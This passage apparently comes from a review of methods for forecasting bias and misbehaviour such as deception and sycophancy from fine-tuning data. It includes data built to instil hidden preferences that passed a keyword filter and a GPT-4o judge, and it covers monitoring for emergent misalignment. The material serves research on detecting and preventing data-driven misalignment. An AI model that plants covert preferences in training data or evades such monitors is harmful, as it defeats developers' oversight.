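Wang and colleagues tested data designed to create preferences for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom, with any visible reference to them removed. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, used as a judge, detected anything in the data. The forecast is the share of answers that name the preferred subject, such as the panda. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

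| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on neutral data lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%, so the biased data may have raised it slightly compared with a neutral run. The method cannot predict a shift that any fine-tuning would cause.

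The good forecasts also benefited from hindsight. Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but someone making a real forecast would not know which value would work best. With 32 training examples about Reagan, the forecast was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model's text began to break down.

For the panda data, the method took less GPU time than fine-tuning: 449 seconds versus 2,519 with Qwen3-14B, and 708 versus 7,371 with Gemma 3. But it did poorly at ranking datasets by risk. Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen would give unsafe answers after training on two sets of ordinary instructions and two sets of code. They predicted more unsafe answers from both instruction sets than from either code set, but fine-tuning produced the reverse.

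A more selective approach measures the data only along directions in a model's activations that correspond to known traits, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found such directions and used them to compare the answers in a training set with the model's own answers to the same prompts. The further the training answers lay beyond the model's own along a trait's direction, the more the model tended to show that trait after fine-tuning. The comparison matters because a flattering answer teaches little to a model that already flatters.

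Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made a similar forecast for preference training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler features, and grouped related features. For each group, they measured how much more often it appeared in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed, but only 58% when they concerned particular kinds of prompt. The researchers also correctly predicted that the training would make the model comply with more unsafe requests. They tested only one model and one dataset, which also supplied the prompts for the comparison, so it is unclear how well the forecasts would carry over to other models and datasets.

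### Reading the data for signs of misbehaviour

Developers can also ask a language model to read the training data and predict the outcome. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 prediction questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, and by more than harmless data would. The researchers found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour.

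Their own forecaster uses a logistic regression to turn four numbers into a probability. The first two are how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier experiments and how often the model misbehaves before fine-tuning. The other two are a language model's ratings of how consistently the dataset encourages this kind of misbehaviour and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind.

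The researchers tested the forecaster on the five most capable models, which it had not seen before, using datasets that were also new to it. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which misbehaviour increased receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not increase, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Combination of four numbers | 0.801 |
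| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| Open model trained on the outcomes | 0.682 |
| Best language model without extra help (Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Each model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting a 22% chance of an increase would give an average squared error of about 0.17. The combined forecaster's error was 0.134, which is a useful but modest improvement.

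Most of the forecaster's accuracy came from its rating of how strongly the data encourage misbehaviour in general, and the dataset affected the outcomes more than the model did. This supports the view that training data determine bias, although the benchmark mixed deliberately harmful datasets with harmless ones, which makes the data's influence large. Chen and colleagues also varied the models far more than the training method. Multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the models usually gave fewer bad answers on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

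### Small runs and early checkpoints

The successful forecasts for language models mostly concern fine-tuning or preference training. Methods that use a model's activations need a pretrained model, so they cannot predict what pretraining will produce. Chen and colleagues' forecaster uses only the data and a few test scores, but they tested it only on fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples.

For pretraining, developers can train small proxy models on the candidate data, or stop a large run early and extrapolate. This works well for the loss, which falls predictably as models and datasets grow. Biderman and colleagues mention some early research on predicting social bias in this way, but they consider it an unsolved challenge to extend this success to bias.

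One reason to doubt such forecasts is that bias does not change consistently with model size. In Ali and colleagues' BERT models, the trend depended on the training text, so ranking two corpora by the bias of small models could give the wrong order for larger ones. The trend can also depend on the test. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that larger models showed more gender bias when filling in missing words but made fewer gender errors on another test, though a greater proportion of those errors followed the stereotype. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found that the correlation between model size and gender bias on one dataset was 0.82 when the questions compared two groups and 0.02 when they concerned only one.

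Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes a related test for fine-tuning. One simple method predicted that misbehaviour would increase if it had increased in most of the other models fine-tuned on the same data. Their forecaster did better, even though it had no access to those results.

An advantage of forecasting from an early checkpoint is that it shares the finished model's architecture, data and seed. Biderman and colleagues report that checkpoints predict the final model's memorisation, its tendency to repeat training text word for word, better than smaller finished models do. Most of the rise in OLMo 2 1B's stereotype scores came very early in pretraining, but the Pythia seeds kept changing rank during training, and in Jain and colleagues' classifiers even the favoured group could change. An early checkpoint may therefore predict the average level of bias better than it predicts which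 run will be most biased or which group will fare worst.

Developers can also monitor a training run instead of forecasting its outcome. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to measure a model's position along seven trait directions at every fine-tuning checkpoint. Applying this to pretraining would be harder, because the directions come from a model that has already learned the traits.

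### How to check a forecast

Anyone who has to judge a claimed forecast of bias can ask for four tests:

1. *Use concepts that played no part in building the method.* If the researchers chose their settings using nurses and mechanics, they should report results for other occupations. They should also fix every setting before seeing the outcome, which Wang and colleagues did not do with α.

2. *Train with several seeds and include a neutral run.* Occupational bias varied widely between BERT models trained on the same text, so a forecast that matches one run may have been lucky. A neutral run shows how much the bias would have changed anyway. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals drifted even when the fine-tuning data favoured none of them, and that the most common preferences drifted most.

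3. *Compare the forecast with raw co-occurrence.* In CLIP, co-occurrence alone explained more than half of the variation in gender bias, so a more complicated method that explains 60% may have added nothing. For fine-tuning, the simplest rival is a forecast that the bias will stay as it is.

4. *Change the data recipe and predict the result before retraining.* Brunet and colleagues did this for word embeddings by deleting articles from the training text. The forecast should give the size of the change in percentage points. A method that only ranks occupations correctly could still tell the developer to use 30% women in the training pictures when the right answer is 48%.
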